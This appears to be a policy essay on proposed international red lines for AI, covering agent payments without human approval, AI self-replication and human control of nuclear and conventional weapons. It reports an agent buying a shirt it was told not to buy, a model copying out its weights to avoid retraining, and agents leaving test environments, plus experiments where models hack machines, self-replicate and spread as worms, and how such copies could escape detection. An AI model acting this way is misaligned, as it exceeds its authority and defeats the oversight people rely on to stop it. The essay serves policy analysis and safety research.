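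Ordinary software has long moved money without a person approving each payment. Direct debits and subscriptions do this routinely, and Knight's router was trading without approval in 2012. Requiring a person to approve every payment is the obvious focal point for a limit on AI, but the limit needs a scope clause to separate AI from ordinary software. AP2 contains a possible clause, which treats a participant as "agentic" if a language model handles its communications. That is a question of fact and needs no test score. A developer could try to evade the clause by having the agent pass its decision to a simple script that makes the payment, so it would have to cover decisions as well as messages.

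Drafters could instead copy the Market Access Rule and forbid agents to spend unless something outside the agent enforces a cap. This is already close to good practice. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that companies are placing the checks outside the model's reasoning, so payments that fail them never go out. The payments company FIS recommends special card numbers for agents, with spending limits, approved sellers and automatic expiry. Such a rule would have required the link that Knight lacked. But a cap of $1 billion would satisfy it, and two rival states negotiating the size of the cap would again have to choose a number.

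An owner can withdraw an agent's permission to spend, but whether they can recover money already spent depends on how the agent paid. Card customers can dispute some charges. But Wagman describes an agent that books a family's flights for the wrong weekend, where every payment was authorised and every seller delivered. Under current dispute rules, it is unclear who should bear that loss. Owners can generally recover a completed cryptocurrency payment only if the recipient returns it.

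### Identity checks and anonymous wallets

Banks check a customer's identity before opening an account. An AI system has no legal identity, so an agent that pays from a bank account is using one that belongs to a person or a company. Investigators can therefore ask the owner who made a payment. But the check identifies only the account's owner, not whoever is operating it at a given moment.

Several large American banks therefore try to detect the agents. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money. Schwab stops a double-digit number of attempted agent logins each week, though this figure doesn't count any agent that passed for a customer.

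In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a person tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has an order from the customer's account, the payment service has a valid charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The permission that allowed the purchase may be weeks old. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. An investigator would need a verifiable chain of evidence across all the companies involved, which the bill would not expressly require.

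Cryptocurrency avoids the identity check because software can generate its own wallet, which is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. In May 2025 the American exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a payment method for software. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains how it works. An agent sends a request to an online service, which replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, the payment settles on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the service grants access. Nobody has to register an account or approve anything.

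Anyone can read that ledger, including a foreign government, but it does not show whether a payment came from an AI agent, a simple script or a person. Blockchains also leave out the names of account owners, which banks know but keep private. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker, could match only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses (about 1.5 per cent) to a named agent. It also attributes 87 per cent of the agent payments it reads to 446 addresses, which would at least give investigators a short list to start from.

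### How far it had spread by late 2026

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis that agents had made more than 138 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by September 2026. FintecDaily puts the total for x402 across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, which is roughly what Knight lost in five minutes. The average payment was about 30 cents, and 87 per cent of the payments on Base were for 10 cents or less. The largest category was payments for the use of AI models.

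These figures probably overstate how many decisions AI agents made, since simple scripts can use x402 too, and somebody usually has to put money in the wallet first. Even so, software was making very small payments on a large scale without anyone approving each one.

Card payments had changed much less. On 13 November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents buy from online shops. Every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how users review the items and the total, then approve with a face or fingerprint scan. The service began with American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set. Some sellers are resisting. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site,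 and United Airlines has announced that it will block them from booking tickets.

AP2's person-absent mode was also largely untried. Lumar, a company that tracks such standards, had found no verified production use by outside companies as of 28 July. So a person still approved most agents' card purchases, mainly because companies had chosen to start cautiously.

### What a rival state could learn

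Banks, card networks and the governments that can order them to hand over records can see all this, but a rival government normally can't. A government with no information is as likely to suspect a crossing when there was none as when there was one, so p equals q in the restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g. The left-hand side is then zero, and no threatened response deters a crossing, however large L is.

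Two governments could exchange statistics on person-absent payments, but each would have to trust the other's figures. Signed mandates would help an inspector because nobody could alter one undetected, but they would not show that the set was complete or that the people marked as present had really approved the payments. An inspector could check approval by asking a random sample of customers, though few governments would let a rival question their citizens about their purchases. If one entry in 1,000 were false, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry.

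The records would also omit much of what a rival cares about. A laboratory whose agents rent computing power might pay a single monthly invoice signed by an accountant, and a government that runs agents in its own data centre would not have to make a payment.

Payment records look more useful for attribution after an incident. If an unknown agent attacks a hospital from a rented server, a bank may have checked the identity of whoever paid for the server. The same records could help find an agent that rents machines to copy itself. Answering a request about one payment reveals far less than giving open access to a country's records, so even hostile governments might agree to do it. The method would fail if the payment came from a stolen card or an anonymous wallet, or if agents used other people's accounts, as OpenAI's did in July.

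## Self-replication without human approval

An agent that can pay for a server could run a second copy of itself there, and the copy could then do the same. Switching off the original would no longer stop the system, which is why the Beijing and World Economic Forum lists both include self-replication. The OECD.AI article describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking, but published definitions differ on what counts as a copy and on whether an AI crosses the line by making one or by being able to make one.

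### What counts as a copy

The Beijing statement from IDAIS rules out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself unless a person has explicitly given "approval and assistance". The ban applies to new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as to exact copies.

A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai used a narrower definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They counted only a running, separate copy with the same functions as the original, which the AI system makes by itself on a machine it has access to. The copy must answer requests, so moving the files is not enough, and it must keep working if the original stops. Because the copy has to be separate, they mainly tested models with published weights. If an agent built on a closed OpenAI model copies its program to another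 computer, the copy still sends every question to OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can stop both by switching those servers off.

The two definitions give different answers on four fairly ordinary cases.

| Case | Beijing statement | Fudan definition |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts more copies of a model when demand rises | Allowed if setting up the service counts as approval | Not covered, because ordinary software makes the copies |
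| An agent launches helper agents | Allowed if the user's permission extends to helpers | Usually not covered, because the helpers depend on the same model server |
| An agent copies only its instructions and memory, to run on a rented model | Banned without approval, if an agent without its weights is still "itself" | Not covered if one company's server runs both |
| A model trains a successor | Banned without approval, if the successor is at least about as able | Not covered, because the successor is not a copy |

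Every day, companies launch helper agents and add copies of AI systems to handle demand, so a rule that banned either would fail at once. The Beijing wording avoids this problem only if a person can approve copies in advance and in bulk. Read strictly, the words "and assistance" also require someone to help make each copy, but cloud services add capacity automatically. The signatories probably did not intend to ban that, but a treaty would have to be clearer.

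Pan and colleagues wrote their definition of self-replication for an experiment, so it makes no exception for copies that somebody wanted. If a company put an agent in charge of adding copies of the agent's own open-weight model at busy times, each copy would count as self-replication under their definition.

An agent that runs on a rented model is the hardest case. Its instructions and memory are small text files. If the agent moves them to another model rented from the same company, that company can cut off both versions. If it moves them to another company's model, control passes from the original developer to the new provider, and the result may behave too differently to count as a copy. Either way, a government could contact the company providing the model, but there would be no such company if the agent held its own weights.

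The Beijing statement also covers successors, which makes some sense because a new system of equal ability would be about as hard to control as a copy. But applying the phrase "similar or greater abilities" requires comparing capabilities, and an AI building its successor is mainly an issue of automated AI research.

### Copying to a machine the agent may use

Pan and colleagues gave 32 models the same simple tools and told each one to replicate itself as a new running instance on a second machine. Both "machines" were isolated compartments on one physical server. The researchers supplied the login details but no list of steps, and they deliberately left out some of the software the copy would need. An attempt succeeded if the model and its agent program were both running on the second machine at the end and replied to a greeting. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of two hours for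 larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on models from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Success correlated with general ability, at about 0.69. A system that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about 6 per cent of cases, so one or two of the other 21 may also have had the ability.

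Based on release dates, Pan and colleagues think some models may have been able to do this since June 2024. If copying to a machine with the login supplied counts as the ability the IDAIS signatories had in mind, models may have reached it about three months after the Beijing meeting. The signatories wanted tests in place before models had this ability, but the tests came later.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, divides replication into 20 families of tasks. It has 86 tasks in total, although the institute's announcement also gives a count of 65. The tasks cover getting hold of a model's weights, installing them elsewhere, obtaining money or computers, and keeping the copy running without people regaining control. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest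 versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 families. Every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, which would have limited its access to ordinary accounts.

RepliBench can support a claim that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A model that fails an essential part of the benchmark probably can't replicate, but one that passes every part may still be unable to combine them. The results are also old, and the institute expected better image generators to soon improve scores on the identity check.

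### Breaking in first

In May 2026 the security research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, including a break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one machine and a small web application with one simple security flaw on another. They told the agent to break in and install a working model on the second machine, along with the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. They named the target but not the flaw. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a query.

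| Model | Weights it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

The percentages in news reports leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring ability, but it more than doubles the figure for GPT-5.4. The number of runs is also small, so on a standard calculation the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. The trend is more certain, since Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6 per cent of its runs.

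The 81 per cent does not count as self-replication under either definition. Opus 4.6 is a closed model and had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen3.5-122B. That model is not a copy of Opus, and it did far worse than Opus on the same task, so it isn't a new system of similar ability either. To copy itself, Opus would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems, which was not part of the experiment. The Qwen models' weights were already on the machine they started from, so their lower rates are the ones that measure self-replication.

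Air and colleagues also made the break-in easy. Each target had one flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and exposed login details in places where few real applications would. But most of the failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but left a working copy in only 19 per cent. When its copies attacked further machines, the rate fell to 9 per cent on the second target and 6 per cent on the third.

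In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the Canadian one. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. Each break-in used a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. They had set up each machine to point to the next, so the copies did not have to search for targets. If every copy had the one-in-three success rate from the main experiment, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 attempts, so the run shows only that such a chain is possible.

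Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, tested whether an agent could find its own way through a network. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, they built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip. In each of 15 trials, they released the worm into an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws and left it alone for seven days. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, through as many as seven generations. The copies on small devices would fail Fudan's test of separateness, because those devices could not run the model and sent their queries to infected machines that could.

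### Ability and act

In all of these results, people had told the system to copy itself or had built it to do so. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, is accurate, but it describes an ability. The World Economic Forum's example of a red line is an act, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", and a successful laboratory test doesn't show that anyone has committed it. Under the Beijing wording, no system "should be able to" do this, so a successful test is itself evidence that the line has been crossed.

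Some studies report that models have copied themselves without being instructed to. Pan and colleagues describe cases in a staged scenario, in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people planned to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents implying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the figure was 0.5 per cent. They also report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as its measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Whether models copy themselves unprompted therefore seems to depend heavily on the conditions researchers set up. This is mildly reassuring about accidents but not about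 misuse, since anyone who wants a worm can instruct a model to copy itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped treating the ability to self-replicate as a limit during a period when measured ability was rising quickly. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the list of thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These changes are defensible, since an ability that small open models share is a poor reason to hold back a particular closed model. But they leave the act of self-replication as a more promising place for a line than the ability.

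### Whose approval

A person can instruct an AI to copy itself without approving each copy. In Palisade's experiment, a single prompt in Canada covered everything that followed, and nobody individually approved the copies in Finland and India. Payment mandates raise a similar difficulty, since a single signature can authorise 50 purchases.

If a general instruction counts as approval, the rule "no replication without human approval" would permit the most dangerous kind of replication, because a criminal or an intelligence service that launches an AI worm has approved the copies. If it does not count, ordinary cloud services break the rule constantly.

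A better rule would require permission from both whoever is responsible for the AI system and the owner of the machine that receives the copy. Cloud services and helper agents normally have both permissions. A worm lacks the machine owner's permission, no matter who launched it. An agent that secretly rents a server has the server owner's permission, but not that of the people responsible for the agent. Palisade and the Toronto team ran their experiments on machines they had rented or built for the purpose, so they would not have broken the rule.

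Drafters could also drop the word "self" and apply the rule to any AI model that an agent installs. This would cover Opus 4.6 installing Qwen on a stranger's computer, which the narrower definitions miss, and nobody would have to decide whether a compressed or slightly altered model is still the same one. But the rule would also cover some trivial installations and overlap with existing laws against hacking, though those laws do not bind states in their dealings with each other.

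Under such a rule, a state could test for the ability as long as it used its own machines. The Beijing wording also allows testing, but a successful test would prove that the state's AI system violates the rule. A government that wants to stay compliant therefore has an incentive not to test, even though governments need these tests to know how worried to be.

Permitting tests also has a drawback, because a state could build a working worm in a laboratory and call it research. The nuclear test ban similarly leaves laboratories free to carry out subcritical experiments. A worm can also escape from a test, and after OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in 2026, rivals have little reason to trust a developer's claim that a network is isolated. Guan and colleagues took more care than most. They used a contained virtual network, built in features to limit the worm's spread, gave it no tools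 for hiding, withheld some details from publication and told the Canadian government what they had found. Palisade's international chain, by contrast, ran on ordinary rented machines with public internet addresses. An agreement could require physically disconnected machines for such work and advance notice of large tests. Notice would also reduce false alarms, because the other side could match an escaped copy to a test it already knew about.

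### What others would notice

A copy is probably easiest to notice while its weights are being transferred. The table shows how long it takes to send various models over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for a home and ordinary for a company.

| Model | Size of the weights | Time to send | Hardware that has run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 terabytes | About 3 hours | Large servers |
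| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | Two data-centre chips |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) | About 13 gigabytes at four bits each | Under 2 minutes | 15 Android TV boxes |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.77 gigabytes | 6 seconds | A small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory |

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports outside experts' view that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in the article that replicating a full model is "not like copying a small worm across a network". He added that models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently need too much computing power to replicate. Few machines on the public internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think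 that finding and getting into such machines is the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

These signs help only if somebody is looking for them and can tell them from normal work. Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models around, and that the agents they tested set up each copy differently, which leaves no fixed pattern to search for. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes. They cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder, which would be enough time for hundreds of rounds of copying. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the Toronto worm is better evidence of adaptation than of concealment, because its makers chose not to make it stealthy.

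A rival government would learn nothing about copies that stay inside a foreign laboratory. But if copies spread outside it, somebody is likely to notice and report one. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being reported, the chance that at least one of 500 is reported is over 99 per cent. A large outbreak is therefore hard to hide, though there may be hundreds of copies to remove by the time anyone notices it.

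Tracing self-replication to its source is harder. A captured copy contains weights, which would usually identify the model, but if the model is public, anyone could have launched it. The copy may also contain instructions. In Palisade's chain, each copy received the original prompt, so an investigator with any one of the machines could have read the instruction that started the chain. Such a prompt would be valuable evidence of whether a person chose to cross the line, although a careful attacker could plant a misleading one.

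Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a criminal anywhere who builds a worm on one of them may cast suspicion on China. This raises q in the restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g, where q is the chance that a state faces a response when it has done nothing. If victims would blame China for 40 per cent of the worms it launched and 30 per cent of the outbreaks it had no part in, p − q is only 0.1. China would then have to face a loss of 100 to be deterred from launching a worm that gained it 10, even though everyone could see the outbreak.

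### When capable models shrink

Confidence that developers would detect a self-replicating model depends mostly on the model's size. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. But size is already a weaker barrier than this suggests. In Palisade's experiment, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded more often than the 122-billion-parameter one from the previous generation, and it needed one rented chip at $1 to $2 an hour.

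Anthropic looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, so a 500-token step of reasoning takes 21 minutes. A 9-billion-parameter model also got itself running on 8 of the 9 types of unfamiliar hardware they tested.

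The researchers tested spreading on eight connected cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

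The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the test's limits. The imitation devices required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and that it still did not show self-replication. Under the Fudan definition, he is right that it did not show self-replication, because the copying depended on a server that the worm did not carry with it. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman acknowledging that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

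The forecast is more open to question because it extrapolates a trend, and matching GLM-5.2 on an easy test would not be enough for real devices with passwords. Very small models are also still unreliable. When Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it three devices to control, it switched on a garage light that was not one of them. Still, the direction is clear, and it makes self-replication harder to observe, because a transfer of a few gigabytes looks like a film or a software update and hardly anyone monitors a television box.

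### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no AI system was publicly known to have copied its own weights to someone else's machine outside an experiment. Some incidents resembled this in part. In July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI's account describes copied code repositories, not weights. In a December 2025 paper mentioned by Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. That agent acquired resources, which is one of the four parts of replication in RepliBench, but it did not copy itself.

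The absence of known cases is moderately good evidence that no large outbreak has happened, since somebody would probably have noticed one. It is weak evidence against isolated copies, because an agent that installed itself once on a poorly monitored server and then did very little might leave no sign that anyone would report.

WannaCry, a worm that used no AI, gives some idea of what an outbreak would involve. In 2017 it reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It relied on a fixed set of flaws, so owners could stop it by installing a software update. The Toronto worm generated a new attack for each machine, and in tests it exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. No single update would stop such a worm, although isolating infected machines and changing stolen passwords would slow it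 down.

A crossing becomes harder to undo as the copies spread. A single copy on a known machine is easy to delete, but once copies are multiplying, defenders have to find nearly all of them. If a worm has infected 10,000 household devices and defenders clean 99.9 per cent of them, ten copies remain. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm of this kind to double every few days. If it doubles every three days and can still find new targets, it will be back to 10,000 in about a month. The defenders would also need help from every country with infected machines, including any that suspects another of launching the worm.

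## Keeping a human decision in nuclear launch and weapons targeting

Unlike self-replication, taking an officer out of a military decision is a human act. A government that does this gives up what is usually called a human in the loop, a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect. The United States and China have endorsed something close to this requirement for using nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed attacks with conventional weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding rule.

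### From Seoul to Lima

In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on military uses of AI, where about 60 of the nearly 100 countries present endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Fortune (2024) quotes its call to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". The omitted words limit this to actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision, so the pledge covers interpreting a missile warning as well as giving the order. The United States endorsed the blueprint and China did not. China had supported a more modest "call to action" at The Hague the year before (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*).

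When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same words in English. The formal Chinese readout, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed" and omits the other two texts' promise to develop military AI cautiously.

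Each government published its own summary of a meeting rather than signing a joint document. The summaries don't define "human control", provide a way to check it or set an expiry date. The sentence doesn't mention AI, so it would rule out a simple automatic trigger as much as a language model.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to it. A reporter asked what had changed since China stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, and Sullivan referred the question to Beijing. China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it is narrower, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice that inform it.

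By early December 2026 neither government had publicly added a definition or a way to check compliance. In December 2024 the US Congress adopted a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, and the United States voted against it. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration of the next summit on military AI, held in Spain in February 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons urged nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

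Meanwhile AI has moved closer to nuclear decisions. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. In a speech the group published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he quoted the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data. Kimball warned that a faster tempo may leave too little time for humans to oversee nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. The Lima sentence permits all of this as long as a person makes the final decision.

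### Why the promise was cheap

Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he called the statement a place to start. In ordinary times a leader has little to gain from letting software launch, and would give up personal control over a government's gravest decision. So the gain g in the restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g, is probably negative. The condition then holds even if nobody can detect a violation, because the left side is zero and g is less than zero.

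The line therefore needs no monitoring while neither side wants to cross it. For the same reason, two years of apparent compliance are poor evidence of what either government would do if it wanted to cross. A government might want to if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. If that fear raised g to 10, and p exceeded q by only 0.02 because launch procedures are secret, the other side's response would have to inflict a loss of 500 to deter a crossing.

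### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had this fear in the early 1980s, when they expected that new American missiles could reach their command posts within minutes. They responded by building a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the recollections of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter.

In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch on Perimeter. Once on, it monitored sensors for the light, ground shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were down, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. The leaders considered a version without the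 officers and rejected it.

Perimeter would probably satisfy the Lima sentence, since leaders had to switch it on and officers had to launch. But the leaders gave conditional approval before they knew whether an attack would come, and software determined whether the condition had been met. The officers could refuse to launch, but they would have had little information beyond what the system gave them, and no superior to ask. If the Soviet Union had removed the officers from the process, it could still have argued that the decision belonged to whoever switched the system on. A stricter text would have to require a human decision after the attack is detected, and name who may make it.

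Perimeter's partial automation may have lowered the risk of a launch by mistake. A leader who sees an uncertain warning and expects to die within minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter switched on, the same leader could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved real. However, the system could itself malfunction.

The public learned about Perimeter in 1993, more than eight years after it entered service, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. A modern equivalent could be harder to find because it might consist only of software. Inspectors under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, could look at missiles and count warheads but did not examine launch software. The treaty expired early in 2026, according to Kimball.

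If two rivals let inspectors into their launch centres, the inspectors might confirm that two officers must turn keys, but they could not rule out a second route to the missiles that bypasses the keys, and the host could change the software after they left. Few governments would allow the visit anyway, since it would show a rival how to disrupt a launch. A government that has removed its officers from the process can put them back at any time before a launch, but it cannot recall a ballistic missile afterwards.

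### Six steps in one attack

The nuclear rule concerns a single, rare decision, and some of its clarity comes from the long-standing line against nuclear use. But armed forces attack with conventional weapons all the time, and each attack involves several smaller decisions. The table uses a drone strike on a tank as an example.

| Step | What a person does | How the person's part can shrink |
|---|---|---|
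| Detect | Watches video for vehicles | Software watches every feed and shows the analyst a few clips |
| Identify | Judges that the vehicle is a tank and whose it is | Software labels it "enemy tank, 94 per cent" |
| Select | Chooses which target to attack | Software ranks the targets and the officer starts at the top |
| Approve | Weighs the military value against the danger to civilians | One approval covers a whole list, or any tank in an area for the next two hours |
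| Fire | Releases the weapon | The drone attacks later, after jamming has cut its radio link |
| Abort | Watches until impact and calls off the attack if something changes | The link is dead, or only a second or two remains |

An army could make every change in the right-hand column without dismissing the officer, and could still truthfully report that an officer approves its attacks. But much of the judgement lies in the earlier steps, and an officer who sees only what the software has found can't notice what it missed.

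The time available for each decision also shrinks gradually. An officer who receives 100 proposed targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. If better sensors double the number of targets, the officer has 18 seconds for each, though the officer's title and controls stay the same.

In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a militant. The officer felt like no more than a stamp of approval. Other officers put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,440 people in an eight-hour shift. With a 10 per cent error rate, about 144 of them would be wrongly marked if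 the officer caught no errors.

For decades, some weapons have attacked targets without a person approving each one. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A ban on such weapons would therefore have to exempt existing ones or require militaries to give them up.

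### "Appropriate" and "meaningful"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before deployment. The Directive also requires realistic testing of the weapon and training for its users.

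The Directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for each attack. Weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision can skip the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. American officials say "appropriate" is flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. For a gun that shoots down missiles, the important judgement may come when a commander decides to switch it on.

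Campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. They want the person to understand the situation, have time to think and be able to stop the attack. This standard is stricter than the American one, because a commander can exercise sound judgement when activating a weapon and then lose all control over it. But an observer could not measure either adjective. For example, twenty seconds might be enough time to consider a strike on a warship alone at sea but not one on a house in a city.

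### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the US military, tried to hold it to a firmer limit. The company's model, Claude, was running on the Defense Department's classified networks, and Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a company set the terms.

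On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

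The department refused to rule out something it said it did not want to do. In Lima, having no plan to do such a thing had been enough for the parties to agree. One difference is that Anthropic could have enforced its terms by withdrawing the model, whereas nobody can enforce the Lima sentence. The dispute was also partly about who may decide such questions, and many people who favour limits on autonomous weapons would still prefer an elected government to set them.

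Anthropic's own limit on fully autonomous weapons was conditional. Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic objected to them on the grounds that existing models were not reliable enough. The limit was therefore a capability line that would move as models improved, although at any given moment it forbade a specific use.

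OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. The contract wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this wording may exclude very little. OpenAI also said it was supplying its models only through the cloud, not for installation in weapons. Where a model runs is more clear-cut than how much judgement a person exercised, but a cloud model can still pick targets for a weapon it doesn't steer.

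### The UN talks

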